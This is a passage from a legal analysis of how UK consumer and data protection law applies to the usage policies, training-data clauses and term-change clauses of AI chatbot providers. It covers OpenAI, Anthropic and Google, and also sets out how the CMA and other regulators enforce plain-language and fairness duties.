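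Providers already write specific rules for the people most determined to evade them. Anthropic found that state propagandists and private companies had used Claude to run fake news sites and networks of fake accounts. It responded by adding a section to its 2026 policy that lists fake reviews, concealed sponsorship, linked websites posing as independent sources and several other methods. If publishing these details helped such groups more than it hindered them, Anthropic would have had reason to keep the section vague. The rules that remain vague mostly affect ordinary users, such as those on insults, AI-assisted work and cruelty to models.

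The objection is stronger where a precise rule would need a number. If Anthropic defined "sustained" cruelty as ten abusive messages, a user intent on cruelty could send nine, and a frustrated programmer could reach ten by accident. Examples work better than numbers for such rules because they show what sort of conduct is meant without setting an exact boundary. Anthropic's section on hacking does this well by naming the security testing it permits, including work on one's own systems and authorised searches for bugs.

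### Rules for unforeseen harms

Providers can also argue that they need broad rules because nobody can list every future misuse. Anthropic's terms for the EEA and Switzerland forbid any conduct that the company "reasonably" considers to expose it or others to any detriment, "including reputational harms". OpenAI's power to act against use that could harm anyone serves a similar purpose.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because AI capabilities change quickly. Anthropic added rules for Claude's control of physical equipment in November 2026, after a year in which the model took on longer and more independent work. A policy written two years earlier could hardly have covered a user who connects a chatbot to a drone.

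That example also suggests a reply, which is that providers can amend their policies. Anthropic does so every year, and its *Usage policy update* (2025) lists user feedback and product changes among the reasons for adding "greater clarity and detail". If a provider revises its policy regularly, it needs a catch-all clause only for serious new harms that arise between updates, and the clause could be limited to those. The provider could reserve the right to suspend an account at once if a use creates a serious risk that the rules do not yet cover. It could also promise to explain the suspension, hear an appeal, and add a rule if the problem recurs.

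The reputational harm clause in Anthropic's EEA terms goes well beyond this, because it covers much that is lawful and even useful. A customer who posts a screenshot of Claude getting a sum badly wrong might harm the company's reputation. Anthropic would have to be reasonable in objecting, and would probably not want the publicity, but customers still cannot tell from the clause which criticism might count.

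Simpler wording need not weaken enforcement. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google announced simpler language and clearer examples, and said it was not introducing new rules or changing how it enforced them. For most of the gaps in the three policies, the provider has already decided what it means and only has to write it down. For the harder ones, such as whether a warning comes before suspension, the provider has to make a decision first.

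### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, also requires intermediary services, such as web hosts, social networks and search engines, to set out in their terms any restrictions on what users may post or upload. The terms must explain how the service moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review, and how its complaints system works. The language must be "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous". Providers must apply the restrictions in a diligent, objective and proportionate way.

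Article 14 is more specific than the UK duty, because it covers the enforcement process as well as the rule. A provider that stated what it bans but did not disclose its use of automated review would breach Article 14. Under section 68 of the 2015 Act, the case against that provider would depend on whether the average consumer needed that information to understand the term.

Whether the Digital Services Act covers an AI chatbot depends on the feature. Its hosting rules concern information that users provide and the service stores at their request, so they fit a page of publicly shared chatbots much better than an answer a model has just written for one person. ChatGPT's web search is easier to classify, because the Act treats a service that searches the web and returns results in any format as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature for the six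 months to September 2025, and the European Commission began to assess whether to designate it as a very large search engine, for which the threshold is 45 million. Designation would add duties, including a short summary of the terms, but Article 14 also applies to smaller services.

The Digital Services Act does not apply in the UK, but OpenAI uses the same terms for all its European users, and UK residents seem to benefit. The terms describe a moderation process that combines automated systems with human review. They also forbid appeals that are "manifestly unfounded", the Act's phrase for abusive complaints.

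### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that let users share content with each other to state clearly and accessibly in their terms how they protect people from illegal content. Search services must publish a similar statement. Services that let users share content must also tell UK users that they can sue for breach of contract if the service removes their content or bans them in breach of its own terms. This requirement is probably why OpenAI's terms state that UK residents "may have the right to bring a claim" if OpenAI takes "certain actions" against their content or account. That wording is unclear because it does not name the actions.

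The Act also requires the largest of these services to have terms detailed enough for users to be reasonably certain whether the company would be justified in removing content or banning someone in a particular case. A ChatGPT user would need similar detail to know whether a betting spreadsheet puts their account at risk. But the requirement applies only to services that Ofcom, the communications regulator, places in the top category, and only to content that users share.

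Ofcom explained in November 2024 how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The Act covers a service if users can share a chatbot's output, or chatbots they have made, with other users. It covers a chatbot that searches several websites or databases as a search service, and it places separate duties on providers of tools that generate pornography. The Act as passed did not cover private conversations with a chatbot that has none of these features. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by requiring all chatbot providers to meet the duties on illegal content.

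Even with that extension, the Act's clarity duties for chatbots would mainly concern illegal material. They would not cover OpenAI's rule on gambling, Anthropic's on cruelty to Claude or Google's on insults, which all restrict generally legal things. For those rules, UK consumers still depend on the transparency requirement in the 2015 Act.

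## Applying the test to terms on users' data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train AI models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. Their data-use terms differ on how long the company keeps a conversation, who may read it, and what the company may still do with it after the user opts out.

As of June 2026, most of OpenAI's rules on users' data were in its Europe privacy policy. Anthropic divides its rules between its consumer terms, whose UK version dates from October 2025, and a set of help pages. Google covers Gemini in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and a long accompanying page of questions and answers.

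| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, until the user opts out | Yes, until the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| How to refuse | Data controls in the account, or a privacy website | Privacy page in the settings | Turn off Keep activity |
| How long chats last | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to five years for training data | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep activity off |
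| Feedback after a refusal | OpenAI may train on it | Anthropic may train on the whole chat | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats |
| Safety checks after a refusal | OpenAI monitors content | Anthropic may train on flagged chats | Google uses chats for protection, with human reviewers |
| People reading chats | Not mentioned in the privacy policy | Not explained in the terms | Yes, for some chats |

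Gemini's "Keep activity" setting controls both chat history and training, though its name suggests only history. The setting is on by default, according to Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment of Google's terms. A Gemini user cannot refuse training and still keep a record of past chats. OpenAI and Anthropic let people refuse training without losing their history. Turning off "Keep activity" also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, including Gmail.

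Google does not use recordings of spoken conversations with Gemini to improve its services unless the user allows it, but it does use the transcripts if Keep activity is on. Someone who knew only the first rule would reasonably think that Google does not train on what they say aloud.

Google is the clearest of the three on human review, though. It tells users that reviewers see some chats, asks them not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see, and warns that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them.

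Under OpenAI's policy, if the company bans an account, it "may retain that data for to protect" its services. The sentence is missing words after "for", possibly including how long OpenAI keeps the data. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the benefits of training "when you allow your content to be used", then explains that ChatGPT trains on conversations "unless you opt out". A user who has never opened the settings has not allowed training in the ordinary sense of the word.

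### How many pages a Claude user has to open

Suppose a Claude user wants to know what will happen to a conversation about their health. They would need six pages:

1. The consumer terms contain the rule on training, the opt-out and two exceptions, but no retention periods.
2. The privacy policy, which the terms ask users to read, sets out the legal grounds on which Anthropic uses personal data.
3. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that training can cover the entire conversation. It also exempts incognito chats and files in connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies their contents into the chat.
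4. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* shows where the switch is and what turning it off does not undo.
5. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods.
6. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes how Anthropic separates chats from the user's email address and filters sensitive details. It also warns that people's rights over training data are limited.

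Some of these pages overlap, and the four help pages are short and much easier to read than the terms. But users have to find them in Anthropic's *Consumers* section, which lists 26 articles. The CMA advises keeping the full terms together, particularly where one term depends on another.

Anthropic's pages do not always match. The UK terms allow training "unless you opt out", while the help pages list chats that "you choose to allow us to use". When Anthropic announced new retention rules in 2025, it told people who refused training that they would stay on a 30-day retention period. A reader could easily conclude that their chats would disappear after a month, but according to the help page, 30 days is how long Anthropic takes to clear a chat from its systems after the user deletes it.

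Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Europe privacy policy, adding new data categories* reports that when OpenAI revised the November 2024 version of its policy, it made the text longer but explained the main controls there, so readers did not have to move between documents. The June 2026 version still has more than 30 links to other pages, some of them repeated.

### Anthropic's training clause

The training clause in Anthropic's UK terms has two sentences and 70 words. The first lets Anthropic use "Materials" to provide, maintain and improve its services, including by training its models, unless the user opts out in the account settings. Under the second, even if the user has opted out, Anthropic will train on Materials if the user gives "Feedback" on them, or if they "are flagged for safety review" for purposes that include advancing Anthropic's safety research.

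The sentences are grammatical and not very long, but a reader has to know that Materials means everything the user types and everything Claude answers. The next section of the terms defines Feedback, which includes pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to the help pages, automated systems flag chats, but the clause omits this.

The bigger problem is that the clause leaves out how much one click gives away. Like the borrower in the *Kásler* case, a Claude user can understand every word about feedback without realising this. Someone who has opted out of training and is using Claude to think through a divorce might press thumbs-down because Claude got a date wrong. Anthropic then stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

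The safety exception also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Automated systems make mistakes, and the chats they are most likely to flag include some that people would least want to share, such as an account of abuse or a question about suicide. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its systems assign to those chats for up to seven years.

Users also need to know that refusing later has limited effect. If a person turns training off in June, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats in future training, but the old chats remain part of any model it has already trained and any training already under way. The average consumer would probably not expect this, since deleting a photo or cancelling a subscription usually ends the matter. A user who knew it might refuse on the first day. The clause could say:

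> We use your chats with Claude to train our AI models unless you turn this off in Settings, under Privacy. You can do this at any time and keep using Claude. If you leave it on, we may keep your chats for up to five years. We separate them from your email address and try to filter out sensitive details. If you turn it off later, we will stop using your chats in new training, but they will stay in models we have already trained and in any training that has started. Two exceptions apply even if you turn training off. If you press thumbs up or thumbs down, we keep the whole chat for up to five years and may train on it. If our automated systems flag a chat as a possible breach of our rules, we may keep it for up to two years and use it to train our safety systems.

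The rewrite is more than twice as long as the original, but it gives users most of what they would otherwise have to collect from four help pages. Every fact in it comes from Anthropic. Its safety exception is narrower than the contract's, which covers "model training" in general, because the help pages mention training models for Anthropic's safety team. If Anthropic also trains Claude itself on flagged chats from people who opted out, the clause should include that.

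The help pages leave two questions that only Anthropic can answer. The first is whether Anthropic deletes the five-year copy when a user turns training off or merely stops using it. The second is whether the safety exception applies to incognito chats, which Anthropic promises not to use to improve Claude.

Anthropic could not use the core exemption to keep this clause out of the fairness test, because training is not essential to the contract. People who refuse it can still use Claude. The clause would have a reasonable chance of passing, since refusing is free and takes a few clicks. Its main weakness is the transparency requirement, because Anthropic has worked out the consequences but published them outside the clause.

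### Explaining data use when people enter the data

Even a well-written clause is separate from the chat box where customers enter their data. The CMA's idea of showing a pop-up about personal data when a customer enters some would put the explanation closer to the chat box.

This is easy for a shop, which asks for a name and address once. A chatbot user may enter personal information in any message, and a warning before each one would be unbearable. The CMA itself cautions against overburdening people. A provider could instead choose the few moments when something happens to the data that the user would not expect:

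- When someone sends a first message, the provider could show whether training is on, next to the switch.
- When someone presses a feedback button, the provider could explain how much of the conversation goes with it.
- When someone uploads a file or connects an email account, the provider could state whether it trains on the contents.

The feedback button matters most, because it overrides a choice the user has already made. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep activity but sends feedback, Google collects their chats from the last 24 hours, including any uploads. Someone who uploads a payslip in the morning and sends feedback about a recipe in the evening may send Google the payslip too. One sentence beside the button would be enough, such as "If you send this, our staff may read your chats from the last 24 hours, including any files, and we may use them to improve our AI."

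A user is more likely to read a short sentence next to a button they are about to press than a definition in section 5 of the terms. People may still close pop-ups without reading them, which is a good reason to use few of them.

### Anthropic's 2025 change on training and retention

Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had switched the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a note for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms. An earlier revision, described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, had set the default retention period at 30 days. Anthropic changed both rules in stages:

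- **28 August 2025:** Anthropic announced the change, emailed its users and began showing existing users a pop-up. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave the deadline for choosing as 28 September.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic moved the deadline to 8 October. Its announcement, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), still has the August date but now gives the later deadline.
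- **8 October 2025:** The new terms took effect for everyone. People who had not yet chosen had to do so before they could continue using Claude.

The new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted early. For users who allowed training, the retention period became five years. The change applied only to new or resumed chats, and users could easily overlook the word "resumed". Training can cover a whole conversation, so a user who added one question to a chat from the previous spring probably brought the earlier messages under the new rules too.

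A press report, *Anthropic users face a new choice*, described the pop-up. It had a large heading announcing updates to the consumer terms and policies, and a big black button to accept them. Below was a small training switch with small lettering, which Anthropic had already set to "On". Technology journalists worried that people would press Accept without noticing that they were agreeing to share their data.

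Anthropic presented the change as "giving users the choice". Users already had a choice, but the change reversed what happened if they overlooked the switch, which kept their chats out of training in July and put them in by October. In the screen's heading, Anthropic called it an update to legal documents, a kind of notice most people have learned to dismiss, and did not mention training.

This design fits poorly with the CMA's guidance, in which the CMA warns that it could be unfair to make consumers opt out of consenting to the collection of their data, "especially if this is in small print that may be missed". The switch was on the same screen as the button and Anthropic also emailed people, so this was not the sort of hidden term that lost Paddy Power the case in *Durber*. But users accepted a new contract and settled a separate question about their data with one button. Two buttons of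 equal size, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", would have got a real answer from them.

### Clauses that let the provider change the terms

The CMA treats a right to change a contract without the consumer's consent as potentially unfair. It considers such a clause more likely to be fair if it is narrow in scope, has reasonable effects, states clear and specific reasons for changes, and gives consumers enough notice and a genuine right to leave.

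Anthropic gave users good notice of its 2025 changes. They had about six weeks between the announcement and the final deadline, and the company explained the main changes in ordinary words. The changes applied to existing chats only if users reopened them. The right to leave mattered less than usual, because users could refuse to have their chats used for training and keep using the service.

Anthropic's reasons for the change count less in its favour. The CMA thinks a reason is more likely to be valid if it comes from outside the business, such as a new law or a change in a published index. Anthropic's reason was commercial, as it wanted more training data to make better models, though it also expected better detection of scams and abuse. A subscriber who joined in spring 2025, when Anthropic trained only on chats that people had volunteered, could hardly have foreseen that training on users'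 chats would be the default by the autumn.

Anthropic would have a good argument that it did not impose the change, because it asked everyone to accept the new terms, as Camelot did with its lottery players. A consumer who agrees to new terms is in a different position from one who simply receives them. The strength of this argument depends on the pop-up, though, because a user who pressed Accept without seeing the switch agreed to the new contract but hardly made a decision about training.

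The clause on future changes is broader. Anthropic may revise its UK terms, "for example" to reflect changes in its services, for security or legal reasons, or to promote safety. Because these are only examples, Anthropic could rely on any other reason, which brings the clause close to the Grey List's entry on changes without a stated reason.

The rest of the clause is better. Anthropic promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that are reasonably likely to affect the user's use of the service or legal rights, except when the law changes or for security reasons. Users who object can cancel before the change and get a refund for the unused part of a subscription bought on Anthropic's website. Refunds for subscriptions bought through an app store depend on the store's terms.

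For data, a right to cancel is less useful than it is for prices. A subscriber who leaves over a price rise stops paying, but a subscriber who leaves over training cannot remove old chats from a finished model. The CMA also asks whether leaving is practical, for instance whether people would have to move digital content to another provider, and somebody with two years of work in Claude would. A safer clause would give up the power to change this setting without an answer:

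> We will not start using your chats in a new way unless we ask you first. If you say no or do not reply, we will carry on as before.

Anthropic would give something up here because it could not treat people who never reply as having agreed. That is probably why it made everyone choose in 2025 before they could continue.

OpenAI promises less about its privacy policy. When it updates the policy, it publishes the new version and date on the page, unless the law requires another kind of notice. It promises 30 days' warning of harmful changes to its terms, but the privacy policy is not part of those terms. Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show people adverts, and promises to "communicate it clearly" if this changes, but it does not promise a notice period or a chance to refuse.

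A summary of changes helps users only if it includes the surprising ones. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) reported that the policy published on 8 June 2026 introduced biometric identity checks, which use physical features such as the face. Anthropic told users in its own summary, under the heading "Verification Data", that it might ask them to confirm their age or identity. The summary did not mention biometrics, although UK law gives biometric data extra protection when a company uses it to identify someone.

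### The duty in data protection law

Article 12 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) separately requires organisations that use personal data to inform people in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in "clear and plain language". This applies in particular to information addressed to children, which matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13.

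| | 2015 Act | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Consumers | Anyone whose personal data the company uses, including employees and people who have never used the service |
| Text covered | All written terms and consumer notices | Information about the use of personal data |
| Required content | No list, but the average consumer must be able to foresee the consequences | A list that includes the purposes, the legal basis, the retention period and the person's rights |
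| Timing | Before the consumer agrees | When the company collects the data, and before it uses them for a new purpose |

A company can meet one duty and breach the other. Anthropic's contract does not mention how long the company keeps training data. That does not breach the UK GDPR if the privacy notice gives the period, but it may still breach the 2015 Act by leaving the average consumer unable to see what they are agreeing to. A privacy notice can also list everything the UK GDPR requires but make the important items hard to find, though a regulator could then object that the information was not easily accessible. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK GDPR, is also one of the authorities that can act against unclear terms under the 2015 Act.

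Under the UK GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of the options. OpenAI and Google both rely on "legitimate interests" to train on chats, meaning they consider their reasons strong enough to do it without asking for consent. Wheeler found the same phrase in Anthropic's 2025 policy, where the interest was ensuring that AI has "a positive impact on society".

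If consent were the legal basis, a switch already set to "On" would not be enough. In the *Planet49* case (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not amount to consent, and the CMA likewise says that consent "requires clear affirmative action". A company that relies on legitimate interests can leave the switch on, but must give people a right to object and present it clearly and separately from other information.

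Words like "allow" and "choose" therefore suggest that the company is waiting for permission, so a user who does nothing may think they have refused. "We will do this unless you object" would be accurate under either law. OpenAI lists the right to object to uses based on legitimate interests near the end of its section on people's rights, but explains how to opt out of training in an earlier section. Readers have to work out that training is one of the uses they can object to.

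### Decisions by data protection authorities

The closest precedent for a notice spread over many pages is a French decision. In January 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million over the information it gave people who set up an account on an Android phone. Google had scattered essential details, such as why it used people's data and how long it kept it, across several documents, and users sometimes needed five or six actions to reach them. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020. Claude users face a similar number of steps, although Anthropic's pages are more specific than Google's were. French decisions do not bind the UK authorities, but the UK has the same rule on accessible information.

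In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy, partly because OpenAI had not properly informed users about it, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about a month later, after publishing more information and giving people a way to object to their data being used for training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI challenged that decision in court, so the changes it made in 2023 are firmer evidence of what a regulator can obtain.

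The Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023, partly for failing to explain its use of data in a way people could easily understand. That case was mainly about children under 13. The Commissioner's best-known cases on generative AI did not lead to a ruling on the wording of a privacy notice. The 2023 action over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, concerned the company's risk assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in 2024.

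In 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on UK users' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Commissioner's office raised concerns. It went ahead a few months later with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. The office said that it had not approved the plan and would monitor it.

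## How the UK duty is enforced, and what could happen to an AI provider

The CMA can fine a company for unclear terms, but its predecessor, the OFT, had no power to fine anyone under the 1999 Regulations and relied mostly on persuasion.

### Complaints and undertakings

A case under the 1999 Regulations usually began with a complaint that a standard term was unfair. The Director General of Fair Trading, who ran the OFT, had to consider the complaint. If he agreed, his staff asked the business to delete or rewrite the term. A business that accepted gave an undertaking, a formal promise to stop using the wording. If it refused, the Director General could ask a court under regulation 12 for an injunction against the term and any other term with the same effect.

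*The Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts Regulations 1999* also let statutory regulators, local trading standards departments and the Consumers' Association (better known as Which?) seek injunctions for the first time. They had to give the Director General 14 days' notice before applying to court, and report the result to him. He and the public bodies could make a business hand over copies of its standard contracts.

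The Director General could publish the results, and the OFT did so in bulletins until February 2005 and then on a website. It named the businesses and usually printed the old and new wording. Microsoft, for instance, had disclaimed all warranties about its technical support except that the support would be "substantially as described". It agreed to promise reasonable care and skill and to provide support within a reasonable time.

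By September 2008 the OFT had successfully challenged thousands of terms, which shows that businesses often gave way. But the figure counts terms rather than businesses or customers, and only successful challenges, so it doesn't show how many firms with similar terms the OFT never contacted. Only one of the 19 groups of examples in the OFT's 2008 annexes was about plain language. However, the OFT observed that unclear wording often causes or contributes to unfairness, so many of its other rewrites also made contracts clearer.

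The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which are official law-reform bodies, assessed the legislation in *Unfair Terms in Contracts* (2002). The 1999 Regulations overlapped with a 1977 Act on clauses that exclude liability, and the two used different concepts and tests. The Commissions reported severe criticism of this complexity. They added that the Regulations had largely copied out the EU directive, using terminology alien to British lawyers and non-lawyers alike, which made the Regulations hard to understand. The 2015 Act later combined the rules for consumers.

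### Whether unclear wording was enough for an injunction

Regulation 7 required plain language but provided no order or penalty of its own for a breach. Regulation 12 allowed injunctions only against unfair terms, so unclear wording alone was not a ground for one.

A firm with an unclear but harmless clause could therefore have refused to change it, but firms often cooperated. For example, one deleted a clause under which the masculine included the feminine. From 2003 the OFT could also seek court orders against breaches of consumer law that harmed consumers collectively. This power arguably covered the plain-language duty, but the OFT seldom needed to test this, because it could usually argue that an unclear term was also unfair.

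### The First National Bank case

The first case the Director General took to judgment was *Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank*, which he brought under the 1994 Regulations. The bank's loan agreements let it keep charging interest after it won a court judgment against a borrower in arrears. County courts usually allowed these borrowers to repay by instalments they could afford. The instalments covered the judgment debt but not the continuing interest, so borrowers who made every payment on time found at the end that they still owed the bank money.

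The High Court refused an injunction. The Court of Appeal held that the term was unfair, but in October 2001, more than six years after the 1994 Regulations came into force, the House of Lords decided in the bank's favour.

The Lords rejected the bank's argument that the core exemption protected the term. This helped the OFT in later negotiations, because a wide exemption would have prevented it from challenging most charges. But they held that the term was fair, because a lender can reasonably expect interest until the borrower repays the loan. In their view, the unpleasant surprise came from the consumer credit legislation and the courts' procedures.

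The OFT's bargaining power depended on businesses believing that it would win in court. *First National Bank* and the OFT's defeat over bank charges in 2009 gave them reason to doubt this, although its victory over Foxtons that year strengthened the belief. The OFT preferred undertakings because court cases were slow and risky, but only a court could give a binding answer on what the law meant.

Today the CMA could instead argue that First National Bank's term was not transparent, because the average borrower would not have foreseen a further bill after paying all the instalments. The CMA might still lose, since the agreement stated that interest continued after judgment.

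### What the 2015 and 2024 Acts changed

Under the 2015 Act, enforcers can seek an injunction against a term purely because it is unclear. The CMA points out in its guidance that this applies to an ambiguous term even if one of its possible meanings is fair. The enforcers include the CMA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, Which? and trading standards departments.

Enforcers no longer have to consider every complaint, and they can act without one. But an authority that considers a complaint and decides not to go to court must give the complainant its reasons.

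The 2015 Act did not provide for fines. A business that lost in court had to stop using the term, and might have to repay customers if the term was unfair, so it risked little by waiting for an enforcer to object. The 2024 Act changed this in two ways:

- Courts can fine a business when the CMA, trading standards, Ofcom or another listed enforcer brings a case.
- The CMA, but no other enforcer, can decide for itself that a business has broken the law, order it to change its conduct and compensate consumers, and fine it. It has had this power since April 2025.

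In both cases, the maximum fine is 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater. The 10% figure is the greater one for any business with a turnover above £3 million, which would include any major AI provider.

One argument for direct enforcement is speed. According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA finished its first case in about five months, helped by the company's agreement to settle. The drawback is that the CMA investigates and decides the same case, and businesses that settle do not test the CMA's view of the law. A business that disagrees can appeal to the High Court, but a settlement discount is a strong reason not to.

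### A hypothetical case against an AI provider

Suppose a US company with no UK office offers a chatbot to people in the UK and has a global turnover of £10 billion. Its terms let it close an account for any use that "may be harmful", without defining harm or mentioning refunds. It closes the account of a subscriber who had been writing a crime novel, and keeps the rest of the month's fee. The subscriber complains to the CMA.

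1. **Choosing the case.** The CMA cannot take up one person's dispute. It looks for cases that affect a whole market or would set a precedent, and a clause that binds millions of users would be a good candidate. It has discretion, though, and might pass the complaint to another enforcer.
2. **Informal contact.** The CMA could start with an advisory letter asking the provider to review its terms. In Freshfields' *The CMA's 2026/2027 Annual Plan* (2026), the law firm reports the CMA's view that these letters have already changed behaviour significantly and save it the cost of a full case. Many disputes would probably end here, with a rewritten clause.
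3. **Opening.** If the provider refuses, the CMA typically sends a case opening letter with the scope of its investigation and a proposed timetable. It also publishes a page naming the company.
4. **Evidence.** The CMA can demand documents, such as the provider's internal rules on what counts as harmful and the number of accounts it has closed. It can also buy a subscription and test the service. If the provider withholds information without a good reason, the CMA can fine it up to 1% of global turnover, here £100 million, with extra daily penalties.
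5. **Provisional notice.** If the CMA still thinks that the clause breaks the law, it sends the provider its provisional findings and proposed orders. The provider can reply, for instance, that it needs flexibility because nobody can foresee every misuse. It can also offer undertakings or settle for a smaller fine.
6. **Final notice.** The CMA could order the provider to rewrite the clause, stop relying on the old version and refund subscribers whose fees it kept. The highest possible fine would be £1 billion.

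The CMA would have a stronger case if it argued that the clause was unfair as well as unclear. An undefined power to close accounts favours the provider, and keeping money for services it has not supplied resembles an entry on the Grey List. If the clause were only hard to understand, the CMA could still order a rewrite and impose a fine, but it would have much less reason to order refunds.

An AI provider could face enforcement even if it had no UK office. Under the 2024 Act, enforcers can act against a foreign business that has a place of business in the UK, carries on business there or directs its activities at UK consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet the last condition, since each has terms for UK residents.

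Collecting a fine from a company with no UK assets could be difficult. But a provider that wanted to keep its UK subscribers and partnerships with British businesses would have good reason to pay.

The likely fine is also far below the maximum. The first fine for breaking consumer law under the new powers was £4.2 million, imposed on the motoring company the AA, according to Mondaq's *Consumer law*. Ashurst reports that the CMA reduced the fine by 97% to keep it proportionate and then by 40% because the company settled, which implies a starting figure of about £230 million. The same reductions would turn a £1 billion fine into £18 million, though Ashurst expects that the reductions may shrink as the regime matures.

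### How the CMA has used its powers

*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), an update by the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, reports that by mid-October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new powers and settled seven. Since April, the CMA had imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported three more investigations in November.

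All seven settled cases were about online pricing. The CMA had opened them in November 2025 in a group of eight, mostly over fees that customers discovered late in a purchase. *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down* (Young, 2026) reports that the ticket site's penalty came with an order to refund more than 50,000 customers. The eighth case, against the ticket site viagogo, had reached a provisional finding by 19 November 2026 (CMA press release, 2026).

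| Company | What the CMA objected to or is examining | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AA | Online pricing | Settled, with a £4.2 million fine |
| StubHub | Compulsory ticket fees | Settled, with a fine of nearly £900,000 and refunds |
| viagogo | Compulsory ticket fees | Provisional finding |
| Euro Car Parks | Failure to answer a demand for information | £473,000 fine, with a separate investigation open |
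| Adobe | A fee for cancelling early | Under investigation |
| Microsoft | What it told subscribers about changes that added its AI assistant, Copilot | Under investigation |

The StubHub and Adobe cases are relevant to AI providers because both are against foreign companies. The CMA's *StubHub UK* (2025) case page names TICKETBIS S.L., the Spanish company that runs StubHub's UK site. The Adobe investigation is against the software firm's Irish subsidiary, much as a case over Claude would be against Anthropic Ireland.

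The CMA's investigation of Adobe is the most relevant case for contract terms. It opened on 19 March 2026 (CMA, *Adobe*, 2026) and concerns a term that charges customers for ending certain membership plans early. It rests on the law on unfair terms and on misleading omissions, meaning the failure to give customers important information. The CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement one year on* (2026) says to expect more cases of this kind against individual companies. If Adobe does not settle, the result could show how the CMA applies Part 2 of the 2015 Act when it can impose fines.

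Unclear wording alone does not seem to be a priority for heavy fines. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists the practices that the CMA has identified as potentially the most serious, including false information, fake reviews, hidden fees, aggressive selling to vulnerable people, and clearly imbalanced and unfair contract terms. An AI provider with a dense but fair usage policy is probably more likely to receive a letter than a fine.

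However, other authorities already use the law on clarity. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, challenged a travel insurer whose terms did not make clear what counted as a 12-hour delay. Montgomery (2026), writing for the FCA in *The not-so-fine print*, reports that the insurer clarified the wording and paid £18,000 to customers whose claims it had wrongly refused. A lender improved its explanation of costs and cancellation rights before launching a product because the FCA had raised concerns while deciding whether to authorise the lender.

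Unclear wording can lead to compensation, as it did in the insurance case. Once the insurer accepted a reading that entitled the customers to payment, it owed them specific sums. An AI user who avoided harmless requests because of a vague usage restriction has also lost something, but that loss is hard to value in money.

### Action on AI providers' terms

The CMA has persuaded at least one AI provider to change its UK terms. Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. Muse is an AI agent that can carry out tasks for its user, such as buying things or booking trips. Meta had told the CMA about its plans several weeks earlier, and according to a CMA (2026) statement on the launch, the two discussed how the terms should reflect consumers' statutory rights. Meta then changed the terms "to make them fairer for consumers".

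The public does not know what changed. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA did not identify the clauses, release a comparison of the versions or formally approve the product. The OFT's practice of printing old and new clauses side by side would have been more useful to other AI companies, which now have to guess which of their own terms the CMA would question. However, the CMA got changes before the first UK customer signed up, which the OFT's complaint-led system was poorly designed to do.

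The CMA also expects suppliers of AI agents to explain the risks and limitations at sign-up, and to tell people during use what happens when they let the agent see more or do more on its own. The contract should match the marketing and not surprise customers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. A clause buried in the terms of service that makes users pay for whatever an agent buys would be an obvious candidate for a challenge.

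On 9 March 2026, the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for businesses that use agents to answer queries or process refunds. Cochrane adds that the CMA is monitoring how companies market AI products and is working with consumer groups. With the Information Commissioner and other regulators, the CMA has also set up a form where people can report their experience of Muse and other agents, which brings it complaints sooner.

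The Microsoft investigation, which the CMA opened in July 2026, is closer to AI. It examines how Microsoft told people about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the new AI features, but it is not about the rules for using Copilot. Australia's consumer authority sued Microsoft over a similar issue in October 2025, alleging that the company had not properly told subscribers they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

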